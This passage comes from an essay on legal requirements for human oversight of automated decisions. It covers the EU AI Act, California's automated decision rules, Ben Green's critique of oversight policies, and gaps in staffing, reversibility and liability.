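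McClune argues that the Act requires someone who can override a system while workplaces penalise whoever does so. This is hard to answer, because a system with a working override button, used by a trained official with formal authority, could satisfy most of what Articles 14 and 26 list. Each override may still make the official miss a productivity target. A regulator could argue that such oversight is not "effective", but the Act does not mention workplace penalties for overriding. It does allow fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties, so McClune goes too far in complaining that nobody explains how to enforce the requirement.

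The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for a later assessment, provided they do not profile people. This is almost the reverse of the reasoning in SCHUFA, where a preparatory score counted as the decision because of its influence. A tool that summarises case files for a committee might qualify for the exemption even though it determines which facts the committee sees.

### California's definition

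California's privacy agency wrote the most concrete definition of human involvement among these laws. Its regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using automated decision technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A manager who can reject a candidate ranking but reads only the ranking would fail the second condition.

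A business that meets all three conditions does not have to give the notice, explanation or opt-out that the rules otherwise require. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision, but the agency dropped that provision. The final version therefore leaves out many of the recommendations that Huq's argument would cover. It also excludes government agencies, and state privacy law exempts much of the data that banks collect about borrowers.

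For decisions that do fall under the rules, a business can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human with the power to overturn the result. Human involvement then comes at the last stage instead of the first. If a landlord has already let the flat to someone else, a rejected applicant who wins an appeal gets the decision corrected but still doesn't get the flat.

### Whether requiring oversight makes matters worse

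All these laws assume that a properly empowered person can improve or at least check an automated decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and disputed this assumption. He argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing or abandoning the system. The reviewer may also take the blame for errors the agency and the developer caused.

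Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

The evidence only partly supports Green's first step. Physicians and teachers missed many planted errors, but child-welfare screeners followed wrong scores less often than right ones. Oversight seems to work when reviewers have independent information and the freedom to use it, which is close to what Sterz and colleagues argue. The Uber appeal also shows that a court can refuse to let symbolic review legitimise a system, though courts find it much harder to detect sincere review that catches no errors.

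Another reply is that reviewers do more than correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe other roles, such as treating people with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. A claimant may value a hearing even if the outcome stays the same. But an agency can use this reply only if it says which role its reviewer has. Green's objection still applies if the agency promises that review will make decisions more accurate but the reviewer only treats claimants courteously.

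Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), proposes keeping human oversight but having institutions check the overseers as well as the software, because both are fallible. This is compatible with much of Green's proposal. For example, testing whether reviewers catch known errors would provide the evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

Green's proposal applies before an agency has refused a claim or collected a debt, when a system is easiest to abandon. But it depends on honest information. The Australian cabinet, for example, approved Robodebt without being told that the scheme relied on income averaging.

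### What the laws leave out

Of the five requirements for a feasible override, the laws deal mainly with authority and information.

| Requirement | GDPR, as applied to Uber | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can change the decision | The overseer can disregard or reverse the output | The reviewer can make or change the decision |
| Information | Evidence beyond the software's finding | Knowledge of the system's limits and how to read its output | The output and other relevant information |
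| Time | No set amount | No set amount, but deployers must give "necessary support" | No set amount |
| Personal cost | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Open outcome | A right to contest, without an automatic pause | A way to stop the system, but no duty to keep decisions reversible | An opt-out or appeal, without an automatic pause |

Staffing is the clearest omission. Apart from the AI Act's rule on biometric matches, none of these laws sets a minimum number of reviewers or a maximum caseload. A benefits agency that cuts its analysts from ten to two may therefore still comply. A regulator could treat extreme caseloads as evidence that review is symbolic, but it would have to investigate them first.

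The law also largely leaves organisations to determine how difficult their decisions are to reverse. Article 22C lets a person contest a decision but does not list suspending its effects among the required safeguards. A benefits agency could therefore start collecting a disputed debt while a reviewer reconsiders it, unless another law prevents this.

Wrong approvals receive less attention than wrong refusals. A rejected applicant has a reason to complain, but someone who receives a loan they cannot repay may notice the problem only after several instalments. By then the decision these laws regulate has already been made, and the laws do not generally require a new human review before each payment. Monitoring the system under general legal duties may reveal a pattern of bad loans but not stop the next instalment on any of them.

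Responsibility is also split between the companies that build systems and the organisations that use them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls the country's rules "patchy and confused" and criticises how freely large developers can pass liability to less powerful deployers. A council may therefore be liable for a model it cannot inspect or change.

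Regulators can act against a whole system, which an individual appeal rarely does. But regulators tend to act late. The Dutch fine came about four years after the last incident it covered, and six years after French drivers first complained.
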